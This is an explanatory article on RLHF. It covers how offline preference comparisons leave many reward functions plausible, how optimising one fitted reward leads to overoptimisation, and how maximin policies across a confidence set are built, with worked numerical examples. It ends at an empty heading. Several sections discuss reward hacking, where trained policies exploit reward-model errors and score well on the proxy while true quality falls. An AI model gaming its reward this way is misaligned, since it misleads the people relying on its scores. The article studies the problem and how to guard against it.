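# Policies robust to every reward function that offline preference data support, compared with optimising one fitted reward model

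## What does it mean for preference data to support many reward functions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it because many qualities of a good response, such as tact or clarity, are easier to recognise than to specify. In the standard version, a developer collects comparisons, fits a reward function (a numerical score for responses) that accounts for them, and trains the system to produce responses that score highly.

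Many reward functions fit any finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they can disagree sharply about responses that people seldom or never compared. The usual practice is to choose the function that makes the observed comparisons most likely and train a policy against it alone. The alternative is to keep every plausible function and use the maximin rule, which chooses the policy whose lowest value across those functions is highest. Comparing the two approaches requires an exact definition of which functions count as plausible.

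### From comparisons to a fitted reward

A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a given prompt. Offline preference data are a collection of response pairs, fixed before training, with a record of which response a person preferred in each pair. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that many methods treat each prompt as a self-contained choice with one response and one reward. In work on robots and games, people compare whole sequences of states and actions instead of single responses.

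Turning choices into numbers takes a model of how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the true reward, the unknown function assumed to generate the recorded preferences. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Equivalently, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that the better response is preferred.

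Fitting means searching for the reward function that gives the recorded choices the highest probability. This function, called the maximum-likelihood estimate or fitted reward, maximises the sum of log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other response) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In practice, developers start from a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until this sum stops rising. Theorists often study a simpler version in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, so only the weights have to be estimated from the data.

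Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People compared A with B a hundred times and preferred A 70 times. They compared C with B four times and preferred C three times. Nobody compared A with C. If we set B's reward to 0, the fitted reward is the logarithm of 70/30 for A and the logarithm of 3/1 for C.

| Response | Record against B | Fitted reward (B = 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
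| A | won 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| C | won 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The fitted reward therefore picks C, on the strength of four comparisons.

The next step is to train the policy on the fitted reward. Developers rarely maximise the reward alone, because a policy free to go anywhere will find responses that the reward model scores wrongly. They maximise

average fitted reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

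The reference policy is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one and averaging over the responses the new policy produces. The coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates a known exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A language model has far too many possible responses to compute the sum needed for this rescaling, so developers usually approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation.

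With three responses, the sum is easy to compute. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each. At β = 1 the trained policy produces C 47% of the time, A 37% and B 16%. At β = 0.1 it produces C more than 92% of the time. The penalty slows the movement towards C, but it is the same whether the response is backed by four comparisons or a hundred. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Helping or Herding?* that KL regularisation does not directly address errors in the reward model. Past some point, further training may raise the fitted reward while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

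### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C changes none of the predicted probabilities, because the formula contains only differences between rewards. With many prompts, one can add a different constant for each. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by some function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The second result follows from the exact solution, where the constant multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels that factor.

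The missing constant therefore doesn't matter when training one policy against one reward, as long as nobody reads a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. It causes trouble when several reward functions are used together. Suppose a second reward model scores A, B and C each 5 points lower than the first but otherwise agrees with it. A rule that takes the lower of the two scores will always use the second model's, for a reason unrelated to the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that minimums and medians across models are meaningless until the constants agree.

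Several methods resolve this ambiguity. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the fitting objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the reward weights to sum to zero. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the average reward of a reference distribution, so they evaluate a policy only relative to that distribution. Setting B's reward to 0 has the same effect in the three-response example.

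More data would not determine the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are unlimited. It also finds that inconsistent raters can be more informative than perfectly consistent ones. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and their inconsistency follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of the gap in reward can be calculated from that percentage. If they always prefer A, the data show only that A is better, not by how much. Inconsistency provides this extra information only if it has the assumed form.

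Skalse and colleagues also say that such ambiguity is harmless if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a similar standard to define an identifiable preference model, requiring only that unlimited data be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The prompt constant meets this standard, but the uncertainty from having few comparisons does not, because it can change which response is best.

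Its size follows from the same formula. If one response has a predicted win rate p against another, each comparison between them contributes p(1 − p) units of Fisher information, and the standard error of the reward gap is one over the square root of the total. The A–B comparisons contribute 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 units. The C–B comparisons contribute 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75 units, 1/28 as much. The fitted gap between C and A is 0.25 in C's favour, with a standard error of 1.18. A conventional 95% interval therefore runs from −2.05 to 2.55, so the data provide almost no evidence about which of the two is better.

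If C had won all four of its comparisons, it would have no finite fitted reward, because the likelihood would keep rising as C's reward grew. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the general condition for finite fitted rewards, which is that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If no chain of comparisons joins two groups of responses, the reward gap between the groups could take any value. For example, comparing poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes gives no basis for scoring a poem against a recipe.

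Almost all of a language model's possible responses have never been compared with another response. Their rewards depend on how the fitted reward model generalises, which the data constrain only loosely. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained each copy five times on the same preferences, again varying the seed. On a benchmark of summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models at the largest size (3 billion parameters) predicted held-out preferences with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which made them nearly indistinguishable by this standard measure. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

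Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found a wide spread in the scores they gave to one short answer about who created Superman. Part of this spread can come from the arbitrary constant, which does not affect which response to a given prompt scores highest. The disagreement over the best summary is therefore stronger evidence.

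### Three ways to draw the plausible set

The plausible set, or confidence set, contains all the reward functions in the chosen class that explain the data nearly as well as the fitted reward. Researchers have defined "nearly" in three ways.

Zhan and colleagues apply a cut-off to the likelihood itself. They keep every reward function r for which

log-likelihood of r ≥ log-likelihood of the fitted reward − ζ,

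where ζ is a slack that the analyst chooses. The definition works for any class of reward functions, neural networks included. With a suitable ζ, the set approximates the functions whose reward gaps, averaged over pairs like those in the data, lie close to the true gaps. About pairs unlike those in the data it promises nothing, which is as it should be. A ζ that is too small can shut out the true reward, though, and so can a class of functions too narrow to contain it. Computation is a further obstacle: Zhan and colleagues describe the search for the best policy against the worst member of the set as hard in general, and they propose a relaxed version for practical use.

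For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Zhu and colleagues draw an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂. It contains every vector of weights θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ≤ f².

The matrix Σ averages, over all the recorded pairs, the products of the differences between the two responses' features. Where the data contain many large differences the ellipsoid is narrow, and where they contain few it is wide. The small positive number λ stops it from stretching to infinity in directions that the data never touch. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true weights lie inside with probability at least 1 − δ if

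f = constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²),

with d features, n comparisons and a bound B on the length of the weight vector. The quantity γ is a worst-case value of p(1 − p), the information in one comparison when the reward gap is as large as the bounds on the weights and features suggest. It makes the guarantee very cautious. If that gap is 5, then γ is about 0.0066 and the first term alone makes the radius 150 times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), before the unspecified constant.

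Statisticians more often build the ellipsoid from the estimated Fisher information, as in the intervals that Liu and colleagues review. This gives a much tighter set, but it relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, which takes a fair amount of data. In the three-response example, A's reward, taken separately, has an interval of 0.42 to 1.28 by the ellipse and 0.43 to 1.29 by a likelihood cut-off with ζ = 1.92, the matching value. For C, which has only four comparisons, the ellipse gives −1.16 to 3.36 and the cut-off gives −0.96 to 4.10. Because the ellipse is symmetric and the likelihood is not, the ellipse includes some low values that the cut-off excludes and misses some high values that the cut-off includes. The method also needs fixed features. When the reward is a neural network whose features change during training, Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may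 not be directly implementable.

With large networks, researchers usually train several reward models and use this ensemble to approximate the set of reward functions that the data support. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five, and Banerjee and colleagues used ten. This approach needs no formula for the set, but five models are a small sample of a space with millions of dimensions, and nothing guarantees that the true reward lies near any of them. The models can also share a mistake. Every model in an ensemble trained by Eisenstein and colleagues gave a good rating to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user.

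An ensemble can miss the kind of uncertainty that the other two constructions handle best. The likelihood in the A/B/C example has a single peak, so training would end at 0.85 for A and 1.10 for C with every random seed. Five models would all give C the same reward, even though that estimate rests on only four comparisons. Resampling the comparisons before each run would restore some disagreement, but about a third of the resamples would contain four wins for C and so yield no finite estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues object that sets computed analytically cover only the uncertainty due to a finite sample of preference pairs, and leave out uncertainty in the representations a network learns in pretraining, which vary with the pretraining seed.

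All three constructions, as these researchers use them, assume the Bradley-Terry preference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's conditions: preferences are transitive and determined by a single number per response, only the difference between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent and unaffected by who is judging. It adds that these conditions often fail in practice. Suppose that the 70 wins for A came from 70 people who would always choose A, and the 30 losses from 30 people who would always choose B. The fit would still return 0.85, and more data of the same kind would shrink the plausible set around that value, even though it doesn't describe the preferences of any of the 100 people.

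*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, avoids this dependence by treating the comparisons as linear constraints on the reward, without assuming a formula for how people choose. The paper also constructs a case in which maximum likelihood fails and its own method finds the best policy. Most of the theory of robust policies still assumes a known link between reward gaps and choices, and its guarantees hold only as far as that assumption does.

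For A, B and C, let the plausible set be the ellipse at 1.96 standard errors. With B at 0, it contains every pair of rewards for which

((r(A) − 0.85) / 0.22)² + ((r(C) − 1.10) / 1.15)² ≤ 1.96².

The ellipse's axes line up with the two rewards because the A–B and C–B comparisons are separate data. The multiplier gives about 95% coverage for any single reward or any single gap between rewards. Coverage for both rewards at once is nearer 85%, and raising it to 95% would require a multiplier of 2.45. For every reward function in the ellipse, A's reward is at least 0.42 higher than B's. C's reward ranges from 1.16 below B's to 3.36 above it.

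## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised against one fitted reward?

In the three-response example, a policy that maximises the fitted reward produces C. This could be a mistake, since four comparisons provide little evidence about C's true reward. Such mistakes are more common than one would expect from the size of the estimation errors alone, because training shifts the policy towards responses that the fitted reward overrates.

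### Two sources of error

Write J(π, r) for the average reward of policy π under reward function r. Let r* be the true reward, r̂ the fitted reward, π̂ the policy trained on r̂, and π* a policy to compare it with, such as the best one under r*. The trained policy's shortfall, J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*), is the sum of three terms:

[J(π*, r*) − J(π*, r̂)] + [J(π*, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)] + [J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r*)].

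If π̂ maximises the fitted reward, the middle term cannot be positive, so the shortfall is at most the amount by which r̂ underrates the comparison policy's responses plus the amount by which it overrates the trained policy's. Zhu and colleagues use the same split to analyse their pessimistic policy.

The comparison policy does not depend on the data, so errors in the fitted reward for its responses go in both directions and partly cancel. The trained policy favours responses with high fitted rewards, which reflect both real quality and luck in the comparisons. It avoids responses whose rewards were underestimated, so those errors do not offset the overestimates.

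Suppose A's true reward is 0.85, as fitted, and C's is 0, the same as B's. C then has a 5/16 chance (31%) of winning at least three of its four comparisons with B. If it wins three, its fitted reward is 1.10 and the policy chooses it over A. The three terms are then 0, −0.25 and 1.10, which add up to a shortfall of 0.85. If C wins two or fewer, the policy chooses A and loses nothing, however badly the fit underrates C.

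The problem gets worse with more rarely compared responses. Suppose there are ten responses like C, each with a true reward of 0 and four comparisons against B. The chance that at least one of them wins three or more is 1 − (11/16)¹⁰, or about 98%. The fitted reward will then almost certainly rank a mediocre response above A, even though each of the ten is as likely to be underrated as overrated. A language model can choose from far more than ten such responses.

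### An error that more data do not correct

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this loss persists however large the dataset grows. The case has one prompt and four possible actions. The reward is a weighted sum of three known features, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons in the dataset, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large n) |
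|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best action is a₄. It appears in no comparison, but its only feature is the one that distinguishes a₁ from a₂, so the data are enough to estimate its reward well. The weight on the first feature is estimated from only one comparison, between a₂ and a₃. Although a₂ is worse by one point, it has a 27% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. If it wins, the data contain no loss to a₃, so fitting raises the first weight until the weight vector reaches the maximum length that Zhu and colleagues allow. Both a₁ and a₂ then score above a₄, and the policy that maximises the fitted reward picks one of them, at a loss of at least 1.

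A 27% chance of losing at least 1 puts the expected loss well above the 0.1 that the theorem states for every n above one. The published proof is looser because it counts only cases in which the record between a₁ and a₂ is not too lopsided. This halves the probability, and the proof justifies the step only for n above 500. A direct calculation covers the smaller datasets. After a₂ beats a₃, the fit avoids the mistake only if a₁ has an extremely one-sided record against a₂, such as six wins out of six, and the chance of this never exceeds about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above one.

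In the split above, the error on the comparison policy's action, a₄, shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the error on the chosen action, a₁, stays near 2.4. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ make the second weight more precise but give no information about the first. Similarly, another thousand comparisons of A with B would leave C's standard error at 1.15.

The example depends on having only one informative comparison, however large n is. If a fixed 1% of comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, a dataset of 10,000 would contain a hundred of them, and a₂ would almost never win the majority. The example therefore applies where some responses remain nearly uncompared at any practical sample size, which is the usual situation for a language model. It doesn't show that maximum likelihood fails whenever coverage is uneven. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic policy's loss vanishes on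 the same data.

### Measuring the decline

Measuring overoptimisation requires access to the true reward, which human preferences do not supply directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels, optimised policies against these models, and scored the results with the gold model.

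They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the fitted reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

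best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β in both formulas, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely improved on chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

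If the fitted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of fitted reward still brings half a point of true reward. Overrating alone therefore does not explain the fall in true reward, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that held for every length in its training data.

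Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which errors produce a decline under best-of-n sampling when the true reward is bounded. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur:

- With normally distributed errors, the true reward keeps improving as n grows.
- With Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off.
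- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average of a randomly chosen response.

If the errors are largest for the worst responses, even normally distributed errors can make the selected response worse than a random one. This could easily happen with preference data if the responses people seldom compared are also mostly bad. Accuracy on ordinary pairs may not reveal the problem. In one simulated failure, the reward model still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. When the highest-scoring of n = 64 responses is selected, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, which hardly affects average accuracy.

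### Does it still happen?

The decline still appears in recent experiments, though not in all of them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round of data collection and training, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. In its medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. In its science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The training scores in both runs came from written rubrics rather than a reward fitted to comparisons, so this is evidence about imperfect rewards generally.

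A gold model can share blind spots with the reward models under test, so human checks are valuable. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which about 90% of prompts received scores above the level that marks equality with a reference answer. Manual inspection showed that many of the high-scoring answers were worse than the reference, and the problem became more frequent and more severe as the score rose. Selection for overrated responses would produce this pattern. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that, across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in its internal representation, far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

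*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models under best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its selected responses higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley-Terry selections lowest. The Bradley-Terry model therefore overrated its selections, but this result alone does not show that the responses got worse as n increased.

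Larger datasets raise the peak gold score slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns.

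The main evidence on the other side comes from Gui and colleagues, who tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one of them, the reward model did best when choosing between two responses (n = 2) and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three other reward models made the results worse as soon as there was more than one response to choose from, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points, and the largest of the three had 340 billion parameters. In separate tests on two sets of mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline up to n = 256 when the reward models were given the full question and answer.

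These tests apply much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning usually does. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 for best-of-32 and about 4.5 for best-of-256, whereas the collapse that Wolf and colleagues measured began near 200. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same improvement, but the difference is large enough that the two results don't conflict. Gui and colleagues themselves prove that a rising curve does not determine what happens beyond the largest n tested.

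### When one fitted reward is good enough

If the fitted reward is within ε of the true reward for every response that either policy might produce, the shortfall is at most 2ε. Collecting about equally many comparisons for each response can make the fitted reward this accurate. Suppose again that C's true reward is 0 and A's is 0.85, but that people compared each of them with B a hundred times. The estimated gap between A and C would have a standard error of about 0.30, and C would get a higher fitted reward than A in only about one in 500 datasets. The comparisons have to cover every response that optimisation might reach, which is practical for a short list of options but much harder for free text.

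Light optimisation limits the damage when coverage is uneven. Best-of-n can produce a response only if it appears among the n draws, so it produces any given response at most n times as often as the reference policy does. The fitted reward's average absolute error on best-of-n responses is therefore at most n times its average on the reference policy's responses. That may be tolerable at n = 4, but at n = 1,000 the bound is too loose to be much use. It is hard to know when to stop, because the fitted reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks. Gui and colleagues used answers of known correctness to choose a limit on n for each task and reward model, then tested the limit on separate data. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised correctness by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point on average over all 65. A developer without such labels has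 to guess the limit. Theory from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the allowable KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Fresh comparisons address the reward model's error on the trained policy's own responses, since people can judge what the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. Wolf and colleagues tested the approach over four rounds. The gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest round's comparisons, which kept the dataset the same size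 as in round one, also prevented the collapse, so extra data alone does not explain the benefit.

The choice of comparisons matters too. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. In their four-action example, that would mean comparing a₁ with a₃ or a₂ with a₄. Either comparison would give information about the neglected first weight, and a few dozen of them would usually correct the mistake. A developer limited to offline preference data cannot collect these extra comparisons.

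## How is a policy chosen to do well against every plausible reward?

A developer who cannot collect more comparisons can still change how the existing ones guide training. The maximin rule scores each policy under the plausible reward function that is least favourable to it, then selects the policy with the highest score. Since comparisons inform us only about differences in reward, the score is a gain over a fixed reference policy. The maximin policy is the π that maximises

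min over r in the plausible set of [J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r)],

where J(π, r) is the average reward of π under r and π_ref is the reference policy. The reference policy gains exactly zero under every reward function, so if it is among the candidates, the maximum is never negative. Comparing π with the best policy for each r, instead of with one fixed policy, would give a different rule, which minimises worst-case regret.

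### Why the rule needs a reference policy

The comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined. If that constant had no limit, every policy's lowest value would be minus infinity, and the rule could not rank the policies. Subtracting the reference policy's value cancels the constant, provided both policies answer the same mix of prompts. Zhan and colleagues give this reason for the subtraction, as do Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*.

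Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and two actions, a₀ with features (1, 1) and a₁ with features (1, 0). A comparison between them depends only on the difference in features, (0, 1), so no number of comparisons can help estimate the first weight, only the second. Suppose λ, the small number that keeps the confidence ellipsoid finite, is 0.01. Without a reference, the uncertainty in the reward is 10.05 times the ellipsoid's radius f for a₀ and 10.00 times f for a₁. Almost all of this comes from the first weight, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Subtracting a₁'s features from both actions reduces the uncertainty to about f for a₀ and to zero for a₁.

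The subtraction can also change which action the rule selects. Without it, the two large penalties nearly cancel, and the rule selects a₀ whenever its fitted reward exceeds a₁'s by 0.05f. With it, the difference must be about 1f. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector from the features does not change the resulting policy. That is true of a policy that maximises one fitted reward, but not of the maximin policy, because the subtraction changes the penalties.

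### Two algorithms

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, uses comparisons of whole sequences of states and actions, called trajectories. The basic version assumes that the developer knows how actions change the state. It works as follows:

1. Fit the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely.
2. Keep every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the fitted function's.
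3. For each candidate policy, find the kept function under which the policy gains least over the reference.
4. Return the policy whose smallest gain is largest.

Any known distribution of trajectories can serve as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one trajectory in each recorded pair, because their guarantee then implies that the learned policy does at least as well as that recorded behaviour. The developer can estimate the reference value under any reward function by averaging that reward over the distribution's recorded trajectories. If the developer doesn't know how actions change the state, a second version of the algorithm also builds a likelihood set for the dynamics and takes the minimum over both sets.

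Steps 3 and 4 are the computationally hard part. Fitting the reward is an ordinary training run, and one pass over the data shows whether a given function belongs to the set. Finding the worst function in the set, however, is a constrained search over every function in the class, and the answer changes whenever the policy does. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood cut-off with a term in the objective, so that training solves

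max over π, min over r of [J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) − η × log-likelihood of r].

A larger η keeps the reward function closer to the fitted one. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward function. The policy update raises the policy's average reward. The reward update lowers the reward of trajectories sampled from the policy, raises the reward of trajectories sampled from the reference, and improves the fit to a randomly drawn comparison. Zhan and colleagues suggest this version for practical use but do not test it experimentally. With neural networks, alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge to the maximin policy.

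Unknown dynamics can make the decision hard even when the plausible set is small. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs problems with observed rewards and only four candidate value functions. The data cover the best policy well, but when there are many states and two opening actions differ only slightly in value, the learner still needs a very large sample to tell which action is better.

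Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic maximum likelihood avoids the search in step 3 by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let x be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference policy's responses. Under weights θ the gain is θᵀx, and its minimum over the ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂ is

θ̂ᵀx − f × √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x).

The first term is the gain according to the fitted reward. The second is an uncertainty penalty, which is large when the policy departs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons cover. The algorithm fits the weights, builds the ellipsoid, and returns the policy that maximises the first term minus the second. The formula ignores Zhu and colleagues' limits on the length and sum of the weights, so its value can be lower, and therefore more cautious, than the true minimum.

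Zhu and colleagues allow any vector as the reference, and suggest the feature vector that appears most often in the data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract nothing, which is equivalent to using the zero vector as the reference. Without subtraction, the penalty is finite only if the comparisons determine every weight, as they assume. Their own example shows that this assumption can fail, because features that describe only the prompt cancel out of every comparison and the data provide no information about those features' weights.

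The formula makes the inner minimum easy to compute, but the developer still has to search over policies, which is simple with three responses and much harder with a language model.

### The maximin policy for A, B and C

In the three-response example, each response's reward relative to B is a separate weight, and the radius is 1.96 standard errors. The worst-case gain over always producing B is 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.42 for always producing A and 1.10 − 2.26 = −1.16 for always producing C. If the policy had to give the same response every time, the maximin rule would therefore select A, whereas maximising the fitted reward would select C.

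A policy that produces A about 95% of the time and C about 5% does slightly better, with a worst-case gain of 0.44. The function least favourable to A puts A's reward at 0.42 but leaves C's at 1.10, so moving a little probability to C raises the policy's value under that function. As C's share grows, the least favourable function gives C a lower reward and A a slightly higher one. When C's share reaches about 5%, that function gives both responses a reward of 0.44, so no further change in their shares can raise the policy's value under it.

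The maximin policy can therefore be random even though, for any single reward function, always producing the best response is at least as good as any mixture. Mixing A and C helps in the same way as diversifying an investment, because the errors in their rewards come from separate comparisons and the ellipse excludes functions that put both rewards at their lowest values.

Changing the reference policy changes the answer much more:

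| Reference policy | Maximin policy | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | A 95%, C 5% | 0.44 |
| Always A | Always A | 0 |
| Always C | Always C | 0 |
| A, B and C a third each | A 65%, C 35% | 0.15 |

With A as the reference, switching entirely to C could lose 2.05 points, and even giving C a 5% share could lose 0.10. With C as the reference, the same uncertainty favours C, because under some plausible functions it is by far the best response and any move away from it would lose reward. The maximin policy is then to always choose C, which also maximises the fitted reward, although only four comparisons support it. With equal shares as the reference, the maximin policy removes B, gives nearly all of B's share to A, and leaves C close to a third, because the data give little evidence on whether C's share should rise or fall.

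In general, if the reference policy is the best policy under some plausible reward function, no other policy has a positive worst-case gain. So the rule gives the developer no reason to replace a poor reference policy unless the data show that another policy is better.

### One reward function for the whole policy

A simpler cautious method replaces each response's reward with its lowest plausible value, then trains the policy on these values. With B fixed at 0, the lowest values are 0.42 for A and −1.16 for C. Any probability on C reduces the score, so the policy always produces A. The 95–5 mixture scores 0.34 by this method, compared with 0.44 under the maximin rule.

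The lower score comes from using one reward function for A and another for C. No single function in the ellipse assigns both 0.42 to A and −1.16 to C. The maximin rule applies one function to everything the policy produces, across all prompts. The minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums, so the response-by-response method is always at least as pessimistic for the same plausible set and reference.

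Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the policy-level minimum to language models. They treat the reward model's last internal representation of a response as its features, and count only the final layer's weights as uncertain. Let e be a response's representation, and let g be the average representation of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. Their method, AdvPO, reduces each response's fitted reward by

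b × eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where b is the radius of the confidence region and M summarises the representations in the preference data. The penalty depends on how far the whole policy has moved and in what direction. If a response pulls the average back towards the reference, its penalty is lower and may even become a bonus. Penalties based only on the uncertainty of each response always reduce the reward, and Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than such penalties.

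M adds up the representations of individual responses, whereas Zhu and colleagues' matrix Σ uses the differences within each pair. In the two-action example, the weight on the shared first feature would count as well measured under M, although no comparison provides information about it. Subtracting the reference responses limits this problem because any features they share with the policy's responses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues include the subtraction mainly to prevent excessive caution. They recommend reference responses whose true reward is positive on average, such as good answers written by people or outputs of the model before reinforcement learning. Comparisons can't verify that the average is positive, because they don't determine the reward's zero point.

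### Origins in game theory

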